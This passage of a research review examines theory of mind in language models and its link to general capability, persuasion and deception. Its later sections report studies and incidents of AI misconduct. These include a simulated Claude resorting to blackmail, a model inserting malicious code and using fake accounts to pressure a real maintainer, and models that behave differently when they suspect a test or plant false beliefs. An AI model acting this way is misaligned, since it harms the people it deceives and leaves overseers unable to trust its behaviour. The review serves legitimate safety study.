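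The reported effect is also somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried changing different numbers of weights and reported the number that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. In one version of Llama, the score for false beliefs about a container's contents even rose, from 87.5% to 96%, while the score for stories in which the character looks inside fell from 41% to 17%. The change apparently made this model more likely to treat every character as mistaken.

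### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in a similar way. Inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found 171 patterns of activity that correspond to emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation. These patterns follow the emotional tone of the conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) describes these results and disputes what they mean.

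The researchers then strengthened or weakened some of the patterns while Claude acted in a simulated company. Strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised how often Claude resorted to blackmail from 22% to 72%. Doing the opposite lowered it to 0%. The patterns therefore affect what Claude does, as well as representing what the text is about.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and leave open whether Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* objects that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the patterns in Claude seem only to change its output.

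The experiment is only indirect evidence on whether correct answers rest on a model of other minds. A pattern that follows the emotional tone of a conversation could help a model recognise that a user is upset. But the experiment measured Claude's own behaviour and didn't test whether changing a pattern also changes Claude's judgement of how somebody else feels.

### Should people have to meet the same standard?

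The evidence that language models represent other minds is strongest for simple beliefs. They answer questions about new stories correctly, and researchers have traced some of those answers to a systematic procedure. Changing what a character could see changes the model's conclusion about what the character believes. Nobody has shown that memorising stories would produce this behaviour.

Defenders of the models can add that people don't reason perfectly either, yet nobody concludes that people have no theory of mind. Adults got about one in six of Trott and colleagues' short passages wrong and failed half of Strachan and colleagues' altered stories. Children may also use shortcuts, as Fabricius's three-box experiment suggests.

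Critics can reply that people and models fail to different degrees and perhaps for different reasons. Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. A person who understands that Mary doesn't know about the mould rarely needs a reminder before predicting that she will buy the Pringles, but several models needed one. A model with a general theory of mind should make that connection without help, and should still succeed when a film replaces the fruit in the story.

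This matters in practice because a theory would make a model's judgements more reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is the main reason Muchovej and colleagues give for caring about the question. A model that relies on many separate habits could do well on every published test and still fail in a new kind of conversation.

The critics have a strong argument against the claim that models have a complete theory linking beliefs, desires and actions, but a weaker one against the claim that models keep track of beliefs. Using general-purpose machinery doesn't by itself count against a model, since people also need ordinary memory to remember who was in the room. But the machinery must represent the right relations between what people see, believe, want and do. The studies of models' internals have found some of the links between seeing and believing, but they didn't examine how beliefs and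 desires together lead to action. The fruit and film tasks do test this, so the most useful next step would be to give them to current reasoning models and to a group of people.

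## Is social ability part of general capability?

People who want social tests in general rankings often argue that no system can be generally capable without social ability. This claim can mean three things. Social ability might be a prerequisite, so that a system without it could not become good at much else. It might be a component of general capability that tends to improve along with reasoning and knowledge because all three have something in common. Or it might be a separate skill that is useful for some jobs.

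Social ability can be part of general capability by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2% of their AGI score, and Google DeepMind's framework lists social cognition as one of ten faculties. But researchers still have to find out how social ability is related to other abilities in practice.

### The argument from evolution

In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes are so clever. They solve difficult problems in laboratories, yet the wild gorillas he had watched in Rwanda seemed to have an easy life, with plenty of food and little danger. He suggested that their hardest problems came from other apes. An animal in a group has to predict what its companions will do, and they change their plans in response. Animals that are good at this leave more offspring, so each generation has to deal with cleverer companions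 than the last.

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar tested a version of this idea, now known as the social brain hypothesis. In 1992, he reported that primates with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain live in larger groups. Extending the trend to humans gives a natural group size of about 150. But when Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer methods in 2021, one method gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 520, which is too wide to be useful.

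Finding food may explain primate brain size better than social life does. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. Ripe fruit is scattered and available only at certain times, so an animal that lives on it has more to remember than one that eats leaves. Fruit may also matter because it supplies the energy a large brain needs.

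A 2018 mathematical model by Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner best reproduced human-sized brains when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% involved cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they make it harder to treat social life as the main cause of human brain size.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same problems to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone. The researchers suggested that early social skills allow children to learn everything else that people in their culture know. This is a better argument than brain size for social ability being a prerequisite for general capability, because it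 explains how social ability could lead to other abilities.

Language models get much of the knowledge that people learn from teachers from text instead, without having to work out what a teacher is pointing at. More generally, whatever led humans to evolve an ability may not be necessary for a machine to have it. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants could fly, but aircraft fly without feathers. The evolutionary argument therefore supports, at most, the claim that social ability was a prerequisite for general capability in humans.

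Human social life may still explain why language models have any social ability, if Kosinski is right that they acquire it as a by-product of training on human text. But a model would not necessarily need social ability for anything else.

### Theory of mind and intelligence in people

If social ability is part of general intelligence, people who do well on other mental tests should tend to do well on social ones too. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at .45 to .50 on average (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*). Theory of mind seems to be more weakly linked to intelligence. A 2014 meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues found an average correlation of .24 between intelligence and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes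 what the person thinks or feels. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because measurement error lowers correlations.

Thomas Coyle and colleagues wrote in the title of their 2018 paper that g predicts "limited variance" among theory-of-mind tests. But Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, say that the same study found a strong relationship between g and theory of mind. Both descriptions can be true if the tests have little in common with each other.

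Suppose two such tests correlate .25. A factor representing what they share then accounts for about 25% of the differences in scores on each test. If g correlates .7 with that factor, it accounts for about half of that 25% (.7² = .49), or about 12% of the differences on each test. In this invented example, g predicts the shared factor well but the individual tests poorly.

Navarro and colleagues reanalysed a larger version of the data, including 278 students with complete scores. The measure of g came from the English, reading and mathematics parts of the ACT, a US university entrance exam. The students also took the eyes test and answered questions about stories in which someone may do something socially inappropriate, such as guessing a person's age wrongly. They concluded that the link between g and theory of mind came partly from the language-based exams, not only from a general ability.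 This is plausible, because a student needs a good vocabulary to choose between words like "contemplative" and "depressed" on the eyes test.

Coyle and colleagues treat g as a cause of success on many tests. Navarro and colleagues prefer to treat it as a summary, like a stock market index, which summarises share prices without causing them. On this view, even a high correlation with g would not show that theory of mind depends on a single general ability.

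Studies of younger people also give mixed results. In *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008) tested 105 children aged 8 to 11 and found no significant relation between theory of mind and general intelligence after controlling for other factors. But one of their two tests was the unexpected-contents task, which most children pass years earlier, so the scores may have varied too little to reveal a relation. In *Genetic contribution to ‘theory of mind’ in adolescence*, Warrier and Baron-Cohen (2018) studied 4,577 thirteen-year-olds. Performance on a theory-of-mind task was related to genetic scores for cognitive aptitude, but not to genetic scores for autism and five other psychiatric conditions.

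In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues analysed 688 students' scores on the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, and a range of intelligence tests. They concluded that emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities one level below general intelligence (g), alongside on-the-spot reasoning and acquired knowledge. How closely emotional intelligence is linked to other abilities depends heavily on the tests used. For example, it was much more closely linked to acquired knowledge in MacCann's earlier work than to vocabulary in Schlegel and colleagues' study.

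Clinical cases show that a person's social ability can differ widely from their general ability. For example, many autistic children have specific difficulty with the false-belief task, although language matters too. In 1995, Francesca Happé found that autistic children were likely to pass only once they had the verbal ability of a typical nine-year-old, whereas other children were likely to pass with that of a four-year-old.

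The patient EVR is another example. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, he still scored far above average on IQ tests, but he lost his savings in a business with an unsuitable partner and went through two divorces. He could still answer questions about social problems well but had difficulty acting on that knowledge, which resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind in language models.

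The human evidence therefore fits the view that social ability is a component of general capability that overlaps with other abilities, especially language, but can be impaired on its own. It gives little support to the view that social ability is a prerequisite for general capability, since some people with serious social difficulties are excellent at reasoning.

### A common factor in language models

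When all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. To look for one in language models, Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face, removed those that were too similar to each other and analysed the remaining 591. These are the correlations between four of their twelve tests:

| | Everyday situations | Arithmetic problems | US history | Health |
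|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic problems | .58 | 1 | | |
| US history | .82 | .67 | 1 | |
| Health | .83 | .75 | .95 | 1 |

Language models that did better on one of twelve tests tended to do better on the others, even when the subjects were as different as US history and arithmetic. The average correlation between tests was .73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people. But none of the tests measured theory of mind or emotional intelligence, so the result doesn't show that social ability is part of that factor.

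Newer data show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found a single factor that explained 75% of the differences. But the pattern depends on the tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study that found an average correlation of .56 and more than one factor.

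Treating models like people in these analyses is a serious problem because models are not independent of each other, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. They learn from overlapping collections of text, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, and companies optimise for well-known benchmarks. If a psychologist measured one child at the ages of 5, 8, 11 and 14 and treated the results as coming from four people, arithmetic, vocabulary and shoe size would correlate strongly because the child was growing.

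Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The main component then explained 77% of the differences in scores, down from 90%. Something other than release date therefore also links scores across the benchmarks, but it could still be the models' training data.

The common factor may also have become weaker when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences between models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for models from September 2024 onwards. The two groups contained only eight and four models, so the drop could be due to chance. This analysis did not include any social tests either.

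### Factor analyses with social tests

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models, with up to 141 billion parameters, on thirteen tasks adapted from psychology. Two of the tasks are social. One uses false-belief stories, and the other uses questions with up to seven levels of nested mental states. The rest cover working memory, attention and control, memory for past events, and awareness of one's own accuracy.

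The main component explained 39% of the differences between models and had a correlation of about .80 with the logarithm of model size. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, it explained 27%. Much of the apparent general ability in this sample therefore came from larger models doing better at most tasks.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether tasks of the same kind are especially closely related. If they are, a model's score on nested beliefs should help to predict its false-belief score, even after accounting for its results on all the other tasks. Using information from the same group of tasks reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could be chance, since about 15% of all possible groupings of the same size did at least as well.

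This result does not support the idea of a separate social ability in these models. But it is not good evidence against one either, because it combines all five groups and the social group had only two tasks. The researchers also left out commercial models, and 51 of the 54 models answered without reasoning first.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets on pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. The two scores correlated at .68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, after the researchers controlled for model size and type.

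This suggests that social tests have something in common besides language. That common element may not be specifically social, because the comparison did not control for reasoning or general knowledge. The tests also overlap somewhat, since the researchers count understanding non-literal language as part of theory of mind.

### Social skills in exams and games

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025), a small study of eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, compared social tests with games and standard benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The games included Private/Shared, in which the model plays a customer who gives information to a service agent and must keep track of what the agent already knows.

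The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two tests rank every pair of models. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models form 28 pairs. If two tests rank 19 pairs in the same order and 9 in the opposite order, tau is 10/28, or .36.

| Skill | MMLU | BBH | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) | .36 | .43 | .98 |
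| Stating what a character knows (SimpleToM) | .29 | .36 | .33 |
| Predicting and judging behaviour (SimpleToM) | −.07 | −.14 | .40 |
| Pragmatics | .93 | .86 | .33 |
| Everyday social knowledge | −.21 | −.29 | −.04 |

Emotional intelligence correlated much more closely with Private/Shared than with either benchmark. It also had a tau of .62 with a game in which one player describes a picture grid so that another can identify it. Momentè and colleagues conclude that social and emotional skills correlate more with performance in games than on standard benchmarks. They call this analysis speculative, and two skills in the table don't fit the conclusion. Pragmatics correlated far more closely with the benchmarks than with Private/Shared, and theory of mind correlated about equally with both.

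EQ-Bench, the emotional intelligence test, may agree with Private/Shared partly because both reward following instructions. In EQ-Bench and the games, the model had to write an answer in the required form. For the tests of theory of mind, pragmatics and social knowledge, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the given answers. A separate test of instruction-following also correlated with Private/Shared (tau = .69).

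The choice of models matters too. Paech found a much closer link between EQ-Bench and MMLU across models that ranged from very weak to very strong. The eight models in this study were more alike, since the researchers chose only those that followed instructions reasonably well. The results are a reason to test social skills in interaction, but they can't establish that these skills are separate from general ability.

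### Is theory of mind useful for working together?

Theory of mind is useful to an assistant that takes instructions, negotiates or teaches. Suppose a pupil calculates 52 − 27 and writes 35. A tutor who only checks the answer can say that it should be 25. A better tutor works out that the pupil thinks you always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, and explains why this is wrong.

Research on human teams gives some support to this argument. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people working in groups. A group's overall performance correlated .26 with its members' average score on the eyes test and .15 with their average intelligence. In 2014, David Engel and colleagues found a similar link in groups that communicated only by text, so reading faces can't be the whole explanation. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported in 2017 that individual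 intelligence explained most of the differences between groups and that the eyes test added little.

The benefit of social ability may depend on the situation. *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* (2019) reports experiments in which groups managed a shared resource that could run out. The researchers scored each group on its members' average g and on the theory of mind of its lowest-scoring member, because one person who misunderstands the others can disrupt the whole group. When conditions improved, groups with higher g did better. When conditions got worse and people had to change their plans, the most successful groups had high scores on both.

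Theory of mind also seems to help people work with AI. In 2025, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with a language model. Those who were better at taking another's perspective did better when working with the model, but not when working alone. The study measured the users' ability, so it doesn't show that a model with better theory of mind would be a better partner. Gong and colleagues tested that more directly, and their techniques for improving a model's theory of mind produced no significant gains in mathematics, coding or editing.

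Instructing a model to think about other minds may not be enough to change its behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text, on tasks that required them to coordinate through non-verbal signals. Telling the models how many levels of belief to consider made no reliable difference to how they behaved. Most models did not produce consistent signals, and when a signal was clear, the other agents often failed to act on it.

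Developers can sometimes give AI agents a complete shared record of what each has seen and done, so that the agents have less need to guess what the others know. But an assistant can't get a complete record of a customer's beliefs, so it still has to infer them. The argument from use therefore supports treating social ability as a separate skill that is essential in some jobs and unnecessary in others.

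### The case that the abilities come apart in machines

The main argument against treating social ability as part of general capability is that AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics, even proving major results, without a similar improvement in social skill. Their scores on social tests remain uneven.

The clearest evidence that social ability isn't a prerequisite for other abilities comes from AlphaGeometry, a more specialised system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its language model had learned only from computer-generated geometry proofs, which contain no information about people. A machine can therefore do difficult mathematics without theory of mind. But AlphaGeometry could only do geometry, so it doesn't show that a system could become good at a wide range of things without any social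 ability.

*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen early general-purpose models on academic benchmarks and a new social test. GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5 on academic knowledge (81.3% against 67.4%) and school mathematics (92.1% against 76.3%), but slightly lower on the social test (54.4% against 55.2%). The models often chose the friendliest answer even when it didn't suit the situation, for example by recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. However, the answer key came from the most popular replies on Reddit, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with Reddit users.

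Newer models have made only modest progress on another test. *Social-R1* (2026) reports these scores on questions about different mental states:

| | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 85.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Desires | 62.8% | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| Emotions | 75.2% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Intentions | 82.4% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Knowledge | 57.8% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| Non-literal communication | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
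| Overall | 73.8% | 78.3% | 78.2% |

The overall score rose by less than five percentage points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while models improved greatly at mathematics. Other work suggests that general progress doesn't reliably improve social ability. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models and found no simple relation between size and performance on false-belief tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither larger models nor standard ways of improving reasoning reliably produce better strategic behaviour with others. In the Decrypto study, reasoning models did no better than an older model on some tests. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* found that skill at recognising emotions did not predict skill in conversation.

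Mathematics leaves models more room to go far beyond people than most social tests do. A proof can be correct even if no human has ever found it, but on most social tests a model with better judgement than the people who set the answer key would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Scores that stop rising at 78% may therefore reflect the limits of the answer key as well as those of the model.

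Uneven scores don't necessarily mean that models are worse than people. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five leading models and 14 people ranked possible responses to social situations from best to worst. The models averaged 75.1% and the people 70.4%. Both groups did worst on communication, which suggests that those questions were harder or had more debatable answers. The sample was small, and all the situations came from Chinese life.

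Scores on some social tests, including FANToM, have risen quickly. Reasoning also helped models with the altered false-belief stories that de Haan and colleagues used, and with the decisions about sharing information in Ackerman's study. Developers introduced this kind of reasoning largely to improve mathematics and coding, so at least some of the same progress has helped with both technical and social tasks.

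A common factor can also exist when models are much better at mathematics than at understanding people, because factor analysis measures whether models that score higher on one ability also tend to score higher on others. If every model were brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at social reasoning, the models best at mathematics could still be the best at social reasoning. To show that the abilities are separate, researchers would need many comparable models in which better mathematics does not go with better social judgement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are one such pair on one test, but the larger studies mostly find that models that are better at other things are better at social tests too. So far, social ability looks more like a loosely connected component of general capability than a prerequisite for it or a completely separate skill.

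## What these tests show about persuasion, deception and other risks

The ability to notice confusion can help a teacher decide when to explain a point again, but it can also help a salesperson decide when to hurry a customer into signing a contract. A model that scores higher on a test of psychological reasoning could therefore be better at helping people, but also at misleading or exploiting them.

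Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, mapped the benefits and risks before much of the evidence existed. Each benefit has a matching risk:

| Use of theory of mind | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a user wants | The model can help even if the request is badly worded | It guesses wrong, and sends a resignation email for someone who was only complaining about their boss |
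| Adapting to the user | Explanations suit what the user already knows | The model slants information, or tells users what they want to hear |
| Responding to feelings | Replies show more understanding | Users reveal too much or come to depend on the model |
| Mediating in a group | People with conflicting goals reach agreement | The model gains too much influence over their affairs |
| Negotiating | The user gets a better deal | People without such an assistant lose out |
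| Judging behaviour | The model considers what people intended | It copies human biases about intentions |

A better theory of mind would reduce the first risk, which comes from guessing wrong, but most of the other risks grow as the model's guesses improve. Street points to research on bullying, in which ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers and victims. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds invasion of privacy to these risks.

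Street's main example of deception was GPT-4 pretending to be visually impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Researchers have since found that training models to be warmer can make them agree with users' mistakes. They have also measured how well models persuade people and create false beliefs.

### A persuasion game with hidden preferences

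In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed MindGames, a game that tests whether a player can plan how to change someone's beliefs so that the person makes a particular choice.

A persuader and a target consider three policy proposals. Each affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own preferences. The persuader can't lie, but can choose which facts to disclose.

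Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety. A proposal gains a point for each effect the target likes and loses one for each effect it dislikes:

| What the target learns | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
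| C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B slows development and increases trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to disclose the facts in the second and third rows but not those in the last. In every game, a fully informed target would choose a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader must lead the target away from its best option using only true statements, as a dishonest salesperson might.

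The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed version of the game, but has to ask in the hidden version. The target is a simple program that answers such questions truthfully but provides no information unless asked. Picking facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games.

The 124 human participants won 29% of their games in the hidden version, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's win rate was not reliably above 10%, the researchers' generous estimate of how often a player would win by luck. In the revealed version, however, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%.

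The model could evidently work out which facts to disclose, but it often failed to find out what it needed to know first. People asked about everything the target knew and valued around 40% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the language models. But seeing the answers didn't help people, so many of them probably had trouble working out which facts to disclose.

### The same game with human targets

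*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, o3, first with the program as the target and then with people. In one experiment the researchers assigned preferences to the human targets, and in another the targets used their own. The table shows how often the persuader won.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden version | Revealed version |
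|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

In the hidden version, o3 nearly always failed to persuade the program, but it persuaded human targets at least as well as human persuaders did. When these targets had assigned preferences, o3 averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 disclosures per game, while human persuaders averaged 1.6 and 1.9. The facts o3 disclosed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can be persuasive without planning theory of mind.

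This seems right, but human targets also made the task easier in harmless ways. They could volunteer what they wanted, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good. When they had assigned preferences, they never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the program would have chosen. So o3's wins in these games are not evidence that it exploited anyone.

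The samples are also small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and o3's lead over human persuaders is statistically significant only in the revealed version. In the last experiment, the researchers excluded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice did not match their survey answers. The failure against the program may also partly reflect how unnatural it is to talk to someone who volunteers nothing.

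### Creating beliefs without conversation

An AI agent can change what people believe without telling them anything, for instance by controlling which documents they see. In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, published a test of this ability. The model receives a goal about what simulated characters should believe, and achieves it by moving people and objects. Suppose Olivia should believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. One solution is:

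1. Bring Olivia into the room.
2. Put the clock in the cupboard while she watches.
3. Send her out.
4. Take the clock out of the cupboard.

This is the Sally-Anne test in reverse, since the model must create a false belief instead of recognising one. Some goals are second order, such as making Olivia believe that Liam believes something. In the hardest tasks, the model must achieve three goals together. The researchers set 120 tasks in each of five places, including a hotel, a hospital and a military base. Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and forty people attempted fifteen each.

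For comparison, the researchers wrote stories whose events produced the same beliefs, and asked the models questions about them. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involve a false belief:

| Model | Produced all the required beliefs | Answered all questions about them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
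| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at answering questions but did less than half as well as GPT-5 at producing beliefs in others. A test made up only of questions would not have shown this difference, which is the one that matters most for deception. People scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and significantly below GPT-5. They used a click-and-drag display instead of text, and the researchers had already screened out anyone who failed two simple tasks.

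Models and people were both better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It is weak reassurance, because the difference may just reflect how much planning each task needs. To give Olivia a true belief, the model only has to let her see what happened, while a false belief also requires hiding something from her. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models.

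The test probably makes deception look easier than it is, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. It also gives the model no reason to influence what anyone believes. High scores show that models can plan around what others will see, but not that they could fool a wary person for long.

### Understanding the listener or supplying facts

In the largest study of persuasion by language models, almost 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

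Giving the models information about the listener made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, even though it included people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in some conditions, details such as their age and political party. This suggests that persuasion does not depend mainly on understanding the listener. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than that basic instruction.

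More persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since another model made more of them when told to make things up but didn't become more persuasive.

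This is good evidence that models can change political opinions without much insight into the individual. It doesn't show that insight is useless, because even without extra information, the models could read what people wrote and respond to it. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, perhaps partly because the model could answer people's objections. A conversation can also include more claims, so the study can't separate these explanations.

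Facts explain changes in behaviour less well than changes in opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. How much people learned was strongly related to changes in opinion but not to changes in behaviour. Something else must have moved people to act, but these results don't show that it was the model's understanding of them.

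Newer systems can outdo expert persuaders in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI with world championship debaters and professional canvassers, among others. The AI kept its advantage after the experts had practised against it and seen what it would have said at key moments. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This success doesn't require better theory of mind, because a model can produce relevant facts faster than any debater.

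Risk assessors therefore cannot assume that a model with a low theory-of-mind score has little influence, or that a persuasive model is good at understanding people.

### Ability and inclination

In the experiments so far, researchers told the model to persuade someone or make them believe something. This measures the model's ability to influence people when it tries, but not its inclination to do so, especially when nobody has asked it to. How well a model can manipulate people may not indicate how often it will try.

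*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures the efficacy of manipulation separately from a model's propensity for it. Efficacy is assessed by whether manipulation changes what participants believe and do, and propensity by how the model behaves. The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India. Some of the participants' decisions had real consequences for them.

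An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about inclination outside such experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project during a cybersecurity test (AISI, 2026). The model created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into accepting the code. The attempt caused no harm. Using fake accounts is an old trick that requires little insight into the victim, so the incident is better evidence of the model's inclination than of its social ability.

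*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. A model can therefore correctly answer how an action would affect people and still take that action, so such questions can't measure what it is inclined to do.

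Models also often recognise when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that suspects a test may behave better, so good conduct in a social test is weaker evidence than bad conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad conduct seriously even when the model thinks the people are simulated.

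### What developers should report

One social score can't cover all of this. A developer should report at least three results for each model:

- its ability to model people, measured in interactive tasks as well as stories and compared with human scores;
- how often it uses this ability against people's interests, both unprompted and when a business deploying it gives it a reason to;
- its effect on users' beliefs and decisions, compared with a control group.

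Developers need to measure how safeguards affect users, not just check that they are in place, because safeguards that sound sensible may not work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five leading models steered people towards sponsored products. Labelling these products "Sponsored" and warning people that the model would promote some products reduced the persuasion rate only from about 61% to 55.5%.

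Developers already publish some relevant results in model cards or system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Google DeepMind included earlier manipulation experiments in its 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro and added results on propensity in the 2026 paper.

Whether a model recognises a test matters for interpreting any measure of its inclinations, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes results on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

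cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The same omission would make a manipulation rate hard to interpret. Developers could report the rate separately for runs in which the model did and didn't appear to suspect a test. A much lower rate in the first group would be a warning that the model might manipulate people more often in ordinary use.
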